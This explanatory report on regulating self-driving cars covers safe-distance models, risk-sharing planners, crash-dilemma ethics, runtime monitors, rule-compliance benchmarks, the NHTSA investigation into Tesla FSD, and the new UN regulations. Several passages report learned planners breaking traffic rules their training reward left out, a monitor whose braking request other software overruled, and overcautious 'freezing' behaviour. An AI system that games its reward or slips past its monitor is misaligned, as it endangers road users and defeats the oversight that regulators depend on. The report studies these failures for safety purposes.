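The standard gives these limits as symbols and leaves the numbers to the designer. The working group's review of published measurements shows how much freedom that allows. In different studies, pedestrians' top speed was 1.8 metres per second when walking, 4.6 when crossing an intersection against the rules, and 12.4 when running. The running figure is roughly Usain Bolt's top speed. It is technically possible, but a car that planned for it could not get down a street with parked vans.

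The choice between 1.8 and 4.6 metres per second is harder. If a person steps out from behind a van 2 metres to the side of the car's path and walks at 1.8 metres per second, they reach the path in 1.1 seconds. A car with a half-second response time then has about 0.6 seconds to brake. A person running at 4.6 metres per second reaches the path before the car starts braking. Two makers could each assume a different one of these speeds and both comply with IEEE 2846, but their cars could drive past the same school at very different speeds.

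IEEE claimed in its slides that the standard alone provided a framework for acceptable risk. The standard does provide a framework, but it doesn't establish what risk is acceptable. According to the IEEE working group's page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, errors in sensing and prediction are outside the standard's scope, and compliance doesn't guarantee a safe system. The group has since published a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, on how to choose and check values. That should help engineers, but a regulator still has to ask each maker which values it chose.

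### Where the proof stops

RSS guarantees only that a car won't cause a crash, so a car could meet that standard and still hit many people who had made mistakes. The fifth rule addresses this by requiring the car to make an evasive manoeuvre, whenever a permitted one exists, if another road user behaves improperly. But the car's duties to other road users limit which manoeuvres are permitted. If a van alongside is already closer than the safe sideways distance, then after the response time the car may not move any nearer to it, even if doing so would avoid hitting a child and only scrape a door. RSS is a reasonable minimum duty, but a regulator should also count the people a fleet injures, whoever was at fault.

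In practice, the car doesn't know the values that go into the formula. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined RSS in a joint project with Intel, whose Mobileye division had developed it. Worn tyres, wet brakes, a downhill slope or a tight bend can all reduce a car's braking below the assured rate. The car ahead may also have better brakes or tyres than the designers assumed. Assuming the worst case everywhere would be safe but impractical. If the taxi always assumed it could brake at only 1 metre per second squared, as it might on ice, the formula would require a gap of 206 metres even on a dry road.

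Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can miss a collision because it compares only where the two vehicles stop. Suppose a car that can brake at 8 follows a loaded truck that can manage only 4, with the other values as before. The car would stop well short of where the truck stops, so the formula requires no gap. But the truck slows down first, and the distance between them shrinks by almost 2 metres before the car's better brakes take effect. A car one metre behind would hit the truck halfway through the stop. The original proof is still valid, because it assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. But the formula could allow a crash if a maker used it with the truck's real braking ability, so Koopman and colleagues supply an extra equation for this case.

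To handle changing conditions, they divide the operating domain into small parts, each with its own braking values and its own proof. The car then has to detect which part it is in, such as dry and flat or wet and downhill. It can still make mistakes, but engineers can test how often it does, which is easier than testing a single assumption meant to cover all weather.

Other drivers may also behave in ways that nobody assumed. No safety model can avoid this problem, because a car that assumed nothing about other people could never enter a junction. Designers can, however, publish their assumptions and check them against recorded traffic. In the merging examples in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021), changing the assumptions about what each car might do substantially moved the boundary between safe and unsafe positions.

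### Planners that share out risk

RSS defines which gaps are too small, but it doesn't help a car choose between two acceptable paths that endanger different people. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp describe a planner they built at the Technical University of Munich to make that choice.

For each path it considers, the planner estimates the risk to every road user, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. A statistical model of American crash data estimates harm on a scale from 0 to 1. One important input is how much the collision would change each party's speed, which depends on their masses. If a 1,900 kg car going 10 metres per second faster than a cyclist hits them from behind, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second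 and the car's by 0.5. The model therefore assigns the cyclist far more harm. The model ignores age, sex and other personal features.

The planner then applies a maximum acceptable risk. Among the paths within this limit, it picks the one with the lowest total penalty for risk, travel time and discomfort. In one example, overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, so the car stays behind. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner chooses based on risk alone.

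The risk cost has four parts:

- the average risk across all road users;
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, which makes unequal paths more expensive;
- the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely;
- a discount on the risk of anyone responsible for the danger.

An invented example shows what the first two parts do. The taxi is passing the van again, and the risks are in arbitrary units.

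| Path | Passenger | Oncoming rider | Courier | Average risk | Average difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the van | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Wide and slow | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| Wide and fast | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

A planner that minimised only the average risk would drive close to the van and leave the courier with most of the danger. With the equality part added, the wide, slow path scores better, even though it creates slightly more risk overall. Many people would accept that trade. But the fast path then ties with the slow one, although it makes two people worse off and nobody safer. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. The third part of the cost function would probably break the tie, since faster collisions do more harm, but the example shows that adding up attractive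 principles doesn't guarantee sensible driving.

The discount for responsibility is the most doubtful part, and the planner would be better without it. Geisslinger and colleagues include it partly to discourage people from running in front of cars they know will stop. The discount never removes a person's risk from the calculation entirely, and the planner also assigns drivers some responsibility for the mass they bring into traffic. But a child who runs into the road is breaking a traffic rule, so the discount makes the child's risk count for less. The team concedes that software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

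The team compared its ethical planner with a selfish one, which considered only risk to the car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. It ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios and looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish one, while the car's own risk stayed about the same. The benefit was less clear in the harm from simulated crashes. The ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to other road users as a whole, which the team attributes partly to the small number of crashes.

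These results show that such a planner can work, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform on real streets. The simulated road users never reacted to the car, so the team couldn't test the discount for responsibility. The team weighted the four principles equally only as an example and says society should decide the weights and the maximum acceptable risk, though elsewhere in the paper it is open to letting individual passengers adjust them.

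The planner soon drew criticism, including a published comment by Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises critics' objections that the planner took some principles out of context and that the principles could directly conflict. The paper adds its own objection that the planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. If a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, the car may have calculated that the gap is safe, but the other driver doesn't know this and might brake or swerve in surprise.

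Their own planner also estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do. They tested it in 683 simulated scenarios with three settings, in which the car minimised only its own risk (selfish), only the risk from other people's points of view (altruistic), or both together (combined). Compared with the selfish setting, the combined one raised the car's risk by about 7 to 9 percent and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8 to 22 percent. The altruistic setting did worst overall because it put so much risk on the car.

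This is a good trade-off if it holds up outside the simulator. In the simulator, too, the other vehicles did not react to the car, and the researchers set other drivers' uncertainty by hand because methods for estimating it are still at an early stage. The percentages also refer to calculated risk, not injuries. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes judging paths by the reasons of everyone affected, including policymakers. Adding more viewpoints may make a planner fairer, but someone then has to choose more weights.

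### How assertive should the car be?

Too much caution also causes problems. Robotics researchers describe a "freezing robot" problem, in which a machine that accepts no risk of collision can't find any path it rates as safe, so it stops moving. Overcautious driving is known to cause blocked lanes, risky overtaking and rear-end collisions. A pedestrian who can't tell whether a hesitating car is waiting or about to go may also step out at the wrong moment.

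*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an attempt to separate acceptable assertive driving from unacceptable aggressive driving, and stresses that the boundary depends on what a society accepts. This issue came up in practice in San Francisco in 2025, when people noticed that Waymo's cars were driving less politely than before.

Bindley (2025) describes several incidents in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. Two Waymo cars zigzagged between lanes in a tunnel. Another set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. A man on a crosswalk said a car began accelerating as soon as he was no longer in front of it. Police in San Bruno stopped one after an illegal U-turn. A resident passed on a friend's report of a rolling stop, though Waymo says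 its cars are designed to stop fully. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that an engineering professor saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing.

Waymo confirmed that the change was deliberate. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", and that they become disruptive when they are too passive. He said Waymo needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. Waymo has decided that its cars will now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as most human drivers would.

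Some passengers are happier. One had avoided taking Waymo cars downtown after getting stuck behind a double-parked car for several minutes. She now finds that they manage as well as an Uber driver, though she says they sometimes pass closer to other cars than a human would.

These are anecdotes, and they don't show whether the cars became more dangerous. Waymo told Bindley that its cars had 91 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. That is reassuring about the service as a whole, but it is the company's own figure and doesn't separate driving before the change from driving after it. Serious crashes are also too rare to reveal a small change in margins quickly. Waymo's cars continuously record how close they pass to pedestrians, cyclists and parked vehicles, and comparing those distances before and after each update would give better evidence.

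"Assertive" also covers two kinds of change that regulators should treat differently. A car can set off promptly when the light turns green, or signal early and commit to a merge, without taking space from other people, and this mostly makes it easier to predict. In one scenario that Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated, the car merged into a narrow gap when other drivers had a clear idea of its movements, and waited for a larger one when they didn't. But accelerating while a pedestrian is still within a step of the bumper saves perhaps a second by using up the pedestrian's safety margin. The maker should have to justify that to the regulator before the car may do it, as with a copied traffic violation.

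### Whom to save in a crash

For many years, public debate about the ethics of self-driving cars focused on a different problem, in which a car can't stop in time and must hit one of two people or groups, so its programmers have to choose the victims. Philosophers had used similar puzzles about runaway trolleys since the 1960s.

*The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports online surveys that asked Americans about such cases. In one, 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people were much less keen to buy such a car, and preferred one that would protect them. Geisslinger and colleagues conclude that makers have a commercial reason to favour passengers. This reason applies as much to the margins a car leaves around other people in everyday driving as it does to crashes.

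The same three researchers then helped create the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors to choose between two fatal outcomes. The scenarios varied nine factors, such as whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. By the time Awad and colleagues published *The Moral Machine Experiment* in 2018, the site had collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

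The sample was large but not representative, because visitors found the site for themselves and were disproportionately young, male and well educated. Another problem was that each visitor had to choose a victim. In a 2020 critique in *Nature*, Bigman and Gray reported that when a survey lets people say that a car should treat everyone equally, most choose that option for features such as age and sex. Awad, Dsouza, Kim and colleagues (2020) published a reply. Even a perfect measurement of what people prefer wouldn't settle what cars should do, since a majority can prefer something unjust.

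Germany had already rejected one of those preferences. In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry issued twenty rules for automated driving. When a crash is unavoidable, the rules prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, though they allow that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the rules, people who create the risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it. The commission thought a genuine choice between one life and another depends too much on the actual situation to standardise in advance.

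The rule against offsetting victims can conflict with the rule for reducing injuries. A car that always chooses the path with fewer expected injuries will, in some crash, hit one person to spare two. The usual way to reconcile the rules is to argue that a general policy of reducing injuries lowers everyone's risk before anybody knows who the victim will be. That argument is persuasive when everyone is equally likely to benefit, but less so for a cyclist on a road full of cars carrying four people each.

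In 2021 the German legislature used section 1e of the Road Traffic Act to require that a self-driving car's crash-avoidance system give human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh them by personal features such as age. Makers may still use age to predict behaviour. For example, a car may slow down more for a child on the kerb than for an adult because the child is more likely to run out.

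*Enter Technico*, Hölzer's (2025) review of a book on the subject by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, describes their argument that the public must decide whom the cars should save. They have a point, because if legislators say nothing, the outcome will depend on whatever cost function an engineer has written. A short statutory ban takes little effort and keeps makers from building cars that rank people.

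But beyond such a ban, regulators should spend little time on dilemmas. To face one, a car would have to detect that it can't stop, predict fairly accurately what each available path would do to each person, and still have enough control to choose. A car with that much information usually had enough a second earlier to brake. When it didn't, its estimates are probably too poor to support a fine moral distinction, and braking hard in its own lane is the sensible default.

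Everyday margins, by contrast, affect people all the time. If each car in a fleet of 3,000 passes thirty cyclists a day, one setting for passing distance applies 90,000 times a day. A regulator that wants to influence how much risk the cars impose should ask the maker what that distance is, what braking it assumes on a wet road, and how fast it expects a pedestrian to emerge from behind a van. The regulator should ask again whenever an update changes the answers.

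## Keeping a learned driving system within the limits

A regulator who asks how much room a car leaves for cyclists expects a number. If engineers wrote the car's planner by hand, they can look the number up, but a learned planner may not contain one. Its passing distance is an unwritten limit that results from millions of numerical settings, called weights, which a training program adjusted until the network produced suitable output.

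### How a network acquires unwritten limits

The most common way to train a planner is imitation. Engineers record expert driving, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between the network's actions and the driver's. Nothing in this process refers to the traffic code. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) points out that this training measures agreement with the demonstrations, which isn't the same as compliance with the law.

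Suppose ten recorded drivers come to a stop sign. Six stop fully, and four roll through at 2 metres per second (4.5 mph). The network has to predict a single lowest speed for this sign, and training penalises the square of its error.

| Predicted lowest speed (m/s) | Penalty for each driver who stopped | Penalty for each driver who rolled | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.60 |
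| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2.40 |

The best prediction is 0.8, the drivers' average speed. The trained network therefore rolls through the sign every time, although most of the drivers it copied had stopped. In Maierhofer and colleagues' study, about one driver in ten broke the stop-line rule at the German junctions. If only that share had rolled here, the average would be 0.2, still twice the speed that counts as standing still under the study's formula.

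Many planners avoid this averaging by learning several typical paths and how often drivers take each. If such a planner chose each path as often as the drivers did, it would roll through the stop sign 40 percent of the time. If it always chose the most common path, it would never roll through this sign, but it would roll every time at a sign where most drivers roll.

In reinforcement learning, the software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and training strengthens those that earn the most reward. The car may therefore not learn a limit that the reward leaves out. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner called CaRL, which its developers had trained with rewards for completing routes. CaRL reached its destination in 73.7 percent of simulated drives, more than any other standard planner in the test. But it both arrived and obeyed the relevant traffic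 sign in only 2.9 percent, the worst result of all. CaRL had no information about the signs, and such information would not have helped it earn more reward.

Engineers can also filter the recordings before training. If they delete all four rolling stops in the example, the network learns to stop, but if they miss one, it learns from seven drives and settles on a speed of about 0.3 metres per second. A filter can remove too much. If engineers delete every drive that crosses a solid line, the planner has no examples of drivers lawfully passing a stopped van, so it may wait behind one.

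### Five ways to impose a limit

| Method | What it guarantees | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated training data | Nothing about any single drive | Staff time; fewer examples of unusual driving | The filter misses bad habits or deletes lawful exceptions |
| Penalty during training | Nothing about any single drive, though violations should become rarer | Writing the rules as formulas; more training | It covers only those rules, and other rewards can outweigh it |
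| Rule supplied as an input | Only that the network has the information | Up-to-date rules; usually retraining | The network ignores the rule, or the information is wrong |
| Runtime monitor | No action that fails the check goes ahead, if the sensing is right and the monitor has the final say | Delay and unnecessary stops | It checks for the wrong thing, or other software overrules it |
| Verified fallback plan | The car can always reach a safe state, under stated assumptions | Constant computing; larger gaps | The assumptions are false, or stopping does harm |

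Dagda and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and text into driving commands and a written explanation, with a penalty for breaking traffic rules. They turned parts of the UK Highway Code on speed, following distance and priority into formal rules. A separate model converts each image into a description for a rule checker, which calculates where a proposed action would take the car. The action scores +1.05 if it obeys the one rule that applies and −1 if it breaks that rule. The training program then subtracts the squared difference between the proposed action and the expert's from this score.

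Suppose the expert kept the throttle at 0.4 while passing a pedestrian who was waiting at a zebra crossing, when the lawful choice was 0. Copying the expert scores −1 and yielding scores 1.05 − 0.16 = 0.89, so the penalty makes yielding the better choice despite the expert's example. But if the image model fails to detect the pedestrian and no other rule applies, copying scores 0 and yielding scores −0.16, so training reinforces the unlawful habit.

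The best version raised the share of rule checks passed from 92.9 to 97.6 percent, cutting failures by about two-thirds. The team scored individual actions on recorded simulator data, and the model never drove the car during the test. The team also used the same kind of rule checker to train and grade the model, so an error in the checker's description of a scene could go unnoticed in the results.

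Supplying rules as inputs works only if the network has learned to use them. Smirnova and colleagues retrained an imitation planner, PlanT-2, on drives that obeyed the signs, and gave it each sign's identity as an input. When they tested it without the identities, the planner's compliance with the signs fell from 90.3 to 28.9 percent. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, added three traffic rules to the text prompt of an off-the-shelf language model and found only a slight improvement in the safety of its first suggestion. Retraining is therefore probably worth the effort, at least for common signs.

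A runtime monitor leaves the network alone and checks its output just before the car acts. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, describe one with five rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, speed, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering. Each rule sets a limit on the throttle and brake or on the steering, and the monitor replaces a forbidden command with the closest permitted one. For a red light at distance $d$, with braking $b$, the highest speed from which the car can still stop is

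$$v = \sqrt{2bd}$$

A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared can stop within 20 metres from a speed of at most 12.6 metres per second. If the car is travelling at 15 metres per second and the network proposes to accelerate, the monitor brakes and leaves the steering unchanged.

Monitors can fail even when their formulas are right. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated encounter with animals crossing the road. A monitor based on the safe-distance model RSS requested braking, but the software that made the final choice kept the original plan because it scored higher, and the car had collisions. The monitor should have been able to block the plan, not just propose an alternative.

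A monitor may also measure the wrong thing. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) notes that the usual methods check distances and speeds and aren't designed to detect when a model has misinterpreted a direction or perceived something that isn't there. Such a monitor could miss a turn into the wrong street if the car kept a safe distance from other road users.

Safety rules can themselves cause violations. The research system in *InterFuserDVS* (2026) has a hand-written rule meant to stop the car at red lights. To keep a false detection from leaving the car stuck, the rule forces it across the junction after 50 seconds of waiting. The car would therefore cross on red at a real light that stayed red for a minute.

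### SanDRA, step by step

SanDRA combines a language model with a monitor and a verified fallback. The language model proposes what to do, and a separate program checks whether the car can do it safely and lawfully. A decision takes six steps:

1. Software turns the lanes, the car's speed and the positions of nearby vehicles into a written description.
2. The language model ranks three pairs of actions. Each pair combines a speed action (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane action (stay, go left or go right).
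3. Software translates each pair into temporal logic. "Accelerate and stay in the lane" becomes a formula requiring acceleration above 0.2 metres per second squared, and a position in the current lane, at every moment.
4. It joins this formula to German rules on following distance, abrupt braking and speed limits.
5. Reachability analysis works out every position and speed the car could have at each moment while obeying the combined formula and staying clear of other vehicles. If nothing is left at some moment, the pair fails and the program tries the next.
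6. The car uses the first pair that passes. If none passes, or the language model doesn't answer in time, it follows a fail-safe path that the software has already computed.

In one example, a car approaches a German junction at 7.7 metres per second, and the user has asked it to drive faster. The language model's first choice is to accelerate into the right-hand lane. This fails because the vehicle ahead leaves the car no reachable position after 2.4 seconds. Keeping speed in the right-hand lane also fails. Slowing down in the current lane passes the collision check but fails once the program adds the traffic rules. The car is going too fast to keep a lawful distance without braking abruptly, which one of the rules forbids without a reason. The car therefore follows the fail-safe path to a stop.

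The analysis slightly enlarges the set of reachable positions to make it computable. If even the enlarged set is empty, that proves the action won't work. If it isn't empty, the car may still have no path it can drive, so it needs the fail-safe path even after an action passes.

The program can predict other vehicles in two ways. It can assume that each takes its most likely path, or it can allow for every movement within set limits, such as a maximum acceleration. The team compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving system based on a language model, in a highway simulator. These are the results for a dense four-lane road:

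| System | Drives without a collision | Steps (of 30) with no collision or rule breach | Distance (m) | Steps spent on fail-safe braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 | 94.8 | – |
| SanDRA, likely paths, no traffic rules | 73.3% | 10.9 | 93.7 | 6.8% |
| SanDRA, likely paths, traffic rules | 96.7% | 19.9 | 68.4 | 25.0% |
| SanDRA, all movements, no traffic rules | 100% | 14.1 | 88.6 | 7.4% |
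| SanDRA, all movements, traffic rules | 100% | 20.9 | 70.1 | 26.9% |

Planning for all possible movements prevented every collision and shortened the distance covered by only about 7 percent compared with DiLu. Adding the traffic rules reduced the distance by another 21 percent, and the car spent over a quarter of its time braking hard. This was partly because the simulator started most drives with the car already too close to the one in front. Even with the rules added, the car broke a rule in about nine steps out of 30. On a less crowded road, the version with likely paths and no traffic rules avoided collisions in 83.3 percent of drives, compared with 93.3 percent for DiLu.

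The last version had a perfect record over 90 drives, including some in two other road settings. Each drive lasted six seconds, so the record covers nine minutes of driving. That would be negligible evidence for an ordinary driving system, but the safety claim here rests mainly on a proof. The proof holds only if sensing is accurate and other drivers stay within the assumed limits.

The language model is also slow. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average to answer, while a check took 0.033 seconds. It would have given only one answer in a six-second drive on a real road. A small model running locally needed 0.67 seconds. The program could check all twelve possible pairs in less time than a language model took to suggest three. So the language model is useful for choosing sensibly among the safe actions, not for making SanDRA safe.

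### How often learned planners break the rules

TrafficSignBench is probably the most direct measurement so far. It tests planners on 5,800 simulated drives, each built around one traffic sign. In the drives that test route choice, for instance, a sign usually prohibits the shortest way to the destination. The main score is the share of drives in which the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Smirnova and colleagues ran each planner alone and again with fixed rules that overrode its actions near a sign.

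| Planner | Alone | With fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| IDM (hand-written, for comparison) | 7.2% | 76.9% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 3.2% | 77.4% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 2.9% | 80.0% |
| PlanT-2 (imitation) | 5.9% | 67.3% |
| PlanT-2, retrained with signs | 72.3% | – |

The planners in the "alone" column did badly, but they had no access to the sign rules. Their scores show that a planner can drive well in general and still disobey signs, not that planners ignore signs they understand. The simulator also supplied perfect information about each sign, so a real car would do worse whenever its cameras misread one.

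The retrained planner broke a sign's rule in only 3.4 percent of drives. In most of its other failures, it obeyed the sign but did not reach its destination. Compliance was lowest, at about 81 percent, at crosswalks and roundabouts, where the planner had to deal with other people. Breaking the rule about one time in five at a crosswalk would be unacceptable on a public road, however low the overall violation rate.

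Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested their monitor on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of rare hazards in the CARLA simulator. The benchmark stages each hazard once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones. A network called TFv6 completed 81.3 percent of the unfamiliar routes cleanly with the monitor, up from 70.7 percent without it. On the familiar routes, the figure fell from 93.3 percent to 92.3. Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3 percent of routes to 3.0, but the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3 percent to 92.0.

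That trade-off is good for pedestrians, but a taxi that drives very slowly on nine routes out of ten isn't ready for service. The comparison is also slightly inexact, because the team ran only the monitored version and took the figures for the unmonitored one from a public leaderboard. When the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, the only permitted command the monitor could find was to stop.

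The monitor's main scores combine rule violations with crashes and delays, so they don't give a separate rate for running red lights. *Safe2Drive* (2026) tested two learned driving models and reported significant red-light violations even in clear, sunny weather, so poor visibility can't be the only explanation.

### What the companies claim

Companies' descriptions of their own systems are much less specific. Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully at stop signs, and Wayve says its system learns from real-world driving. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues cite a 2025 technical report whose title describes Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 model as connecting reasoning and action prediction to handle rare situations. Tesla classes Full Self-Driving (FSD) as driver assistance that needs a fully attentive driver at all times.

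These claims are about design, and none includes a violation rate. A regulator should ask each company whether a separate program can block the network's plan, which rules that program checks, and how often it intervenes.

### The investigation into Tesla

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. It covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries, with no deaths. The reports describe three main types of violation, and some incidents involve more than one:

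- Cars entered junctions against a red light. Six of these cases ended in crashes, four of them with injuries.
- Cars entered lanes for oncoming traffic, crossed double yellow lines, or tried to turn the wrong way into a road.
- Cars went straight on from turn-only lanes, or turned from lanes meant for going straight.

Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. Tesla has since acted to address the problem there, but that doesn't show that similar junctions elsewhere are safe. Tesla could remove the rolling stops it recalled in 2022 because they were a feature. If a trained network has learned to run red lights, there may be no comparable setting to switch off.

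FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the human in the Tesla is the legal driver, and the investigation concentrates on whether FSD acts so unexpectedly that this person can't supervise it. In at least some red-light cases, the car stopped completely and then set off. A driver who has just watched the car stop correctly has little reason to be ready for this, and if it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it is 4 metres into the junction after two seconds.

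By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had received 62 complaints and identified 14 crash reports and 4 media reports (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). The case was then still a preliminary evaluation, which Carrier Management (2025) describes as the first step before NHTSA can seek a recall.

*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports a later fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which Tesla's data confirm that driver assistance was on. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency was also reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA put the affected fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. The allegation is unproven, but where a robotaxi has no human driver, Tesla can't argue that someone should have been supervising.

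### What an inspector can read

A trained network is a very long list of numbers. No single number means "stop at red", and an inspector can't tell from reading them whether the car rolls through stop signs. The material around the network is easier to read. It includes the reward function, the scripts that filtered the training data, the recordings themselves if the company kept them, and the code of any monitor. A British safety principle also covers training data.

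Logs can help locate a fault. For each crash, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including how the system classified the signal, whether this conflicted with the map, what the car planned to do and what warnings it gave. The fault is in sensing if the log records a green light when the light was red, and in planning if it records a red light and a plan to proceed.

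But the company decides what to record and label. NHTSA has upgraded a separate investigation, into FSD in poor visibility, to an engineering analysis. In that investigation, Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying crashes uniformly. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency as saying it believes this could have led to under-reporting.

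The written explanations from a vision-language-action model are weaker evidence than they seem. In Dagda and colleagues' model, one part of the network produces the driving command and another produces the text, so the text can describe the car as yielding to a pedestrian when the command is for something else. Even when the two agree, the text doesn't prove why the car acted.

An inspector can learn more by changing an input and observing the result, as Smirnova and colleagues did when they removed the signs' identities from what the planner received. Compliance collapsed for most signs, so the planner had been using them. At one type of crosswalk, compliance stayed at 100 percent because the road markings and pedestrians provided the same information. That planner might fail at a crosswalk where the paint is worn and no pedestrians are in view yet, so an inspector would know to test it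 there.

Mathematical verification can go a little further. According to Manas and colleagues, researchers can check approximately whether small changes to an input could alter a system's conclusion, but exact checks become impractical for large networks. Such a check might establish that altering a few pixels in one image of a stop sign won't make the system read it as a speed limit sign, though it can't cover every stop sign the car will meet.

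Inspecting the network therefore cannot prove that it has no unlawful habits, but a monitor's records can reveal some of them. If the monitor repeatedly blocks the network's plan at the same kind of junction, the network has probably learned something there that its engineers didn't intend, and they should find out what it is before an update weakens the monitor.

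## Testing a car's conduct before it is allowed on the road

Nobody can tell from a learned planner's weights whether it will stop at a red light, so an authority approving the car must judge how it behaves in tests and how carefully its maker works. In the European Union and Japan, an official body must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. American makers certify their own vehicles, although states such as California require a permit to run driverless ones.

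### The two UN regulations

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved two regulations on automated driving systems, with matching technical requirements. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how they differ legally. UN Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, and each of them recognises approvals granted by the others. Global Technical Regulation 26 covers a wider group, including the United States, China and Canada, but it is only a template that each country can choose to write into its own law.

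The forum established the global regulation on 24 June 2026, with the United States and China both voting for it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. Regulation 185 takes longer because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put entry into force about one month after the vote, which is too early for Regulation 185.

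Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the global text into its own regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the guidance may include chapters on safety cases and on how a car should obey the laws of several jurisdictions.

### What the authority checks

The UN's guidance document for the two regulations works through the requirements in roughly this order:

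1. The maker has described the operating domain.
2. In ordinary traffic, the car obeys traffic law, detects whatever matters to its driving and responds to it.
3. In a critical situation, such as another car cutting in, it doesn't cause a collision. If it can't avoid one, it tries to make it less severe.
4. When something in the car fails, such as a camera, the car falls back to a minimal risk condition.
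5. The maker has a safety management system, meaning the procedures and audits by which it finds hazards and decides whether software is fit to release. The system covers the whole life of the car.
6. The safety case is convincing, and the simulators and test tracks behind it are good enough to rely on.
7. After launch, the maker monitors its cars and reports safety problems, and the cars store the data that investigators need.

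The regulations set few fixed tests. They rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria, as Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). This is sensible, since no fixed set of tests could cover everything a car might meet in a city, and makers could tune their cars to pass any tests they knew in advance. But two authorities could reach different decisions from the same evidence, and under Regulation 185 a strict country would then generally have to recognise a lenient country's approval.

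The guidance document should narrow such differences, but the forum won't vote on it until March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Regulation 185 could therefore apply for about two months before its guidance is final. The regulation itself also has gaps. In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper identifying requirements with no provision for assessing them, and assessments with no matching requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

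UN News quotes the UN body responsible for the regulations as saying that makers must demonstrate "compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track testing, and real‑world trials". This leaves open how much compliance is enough and what counts as compliance when two rules conflict.

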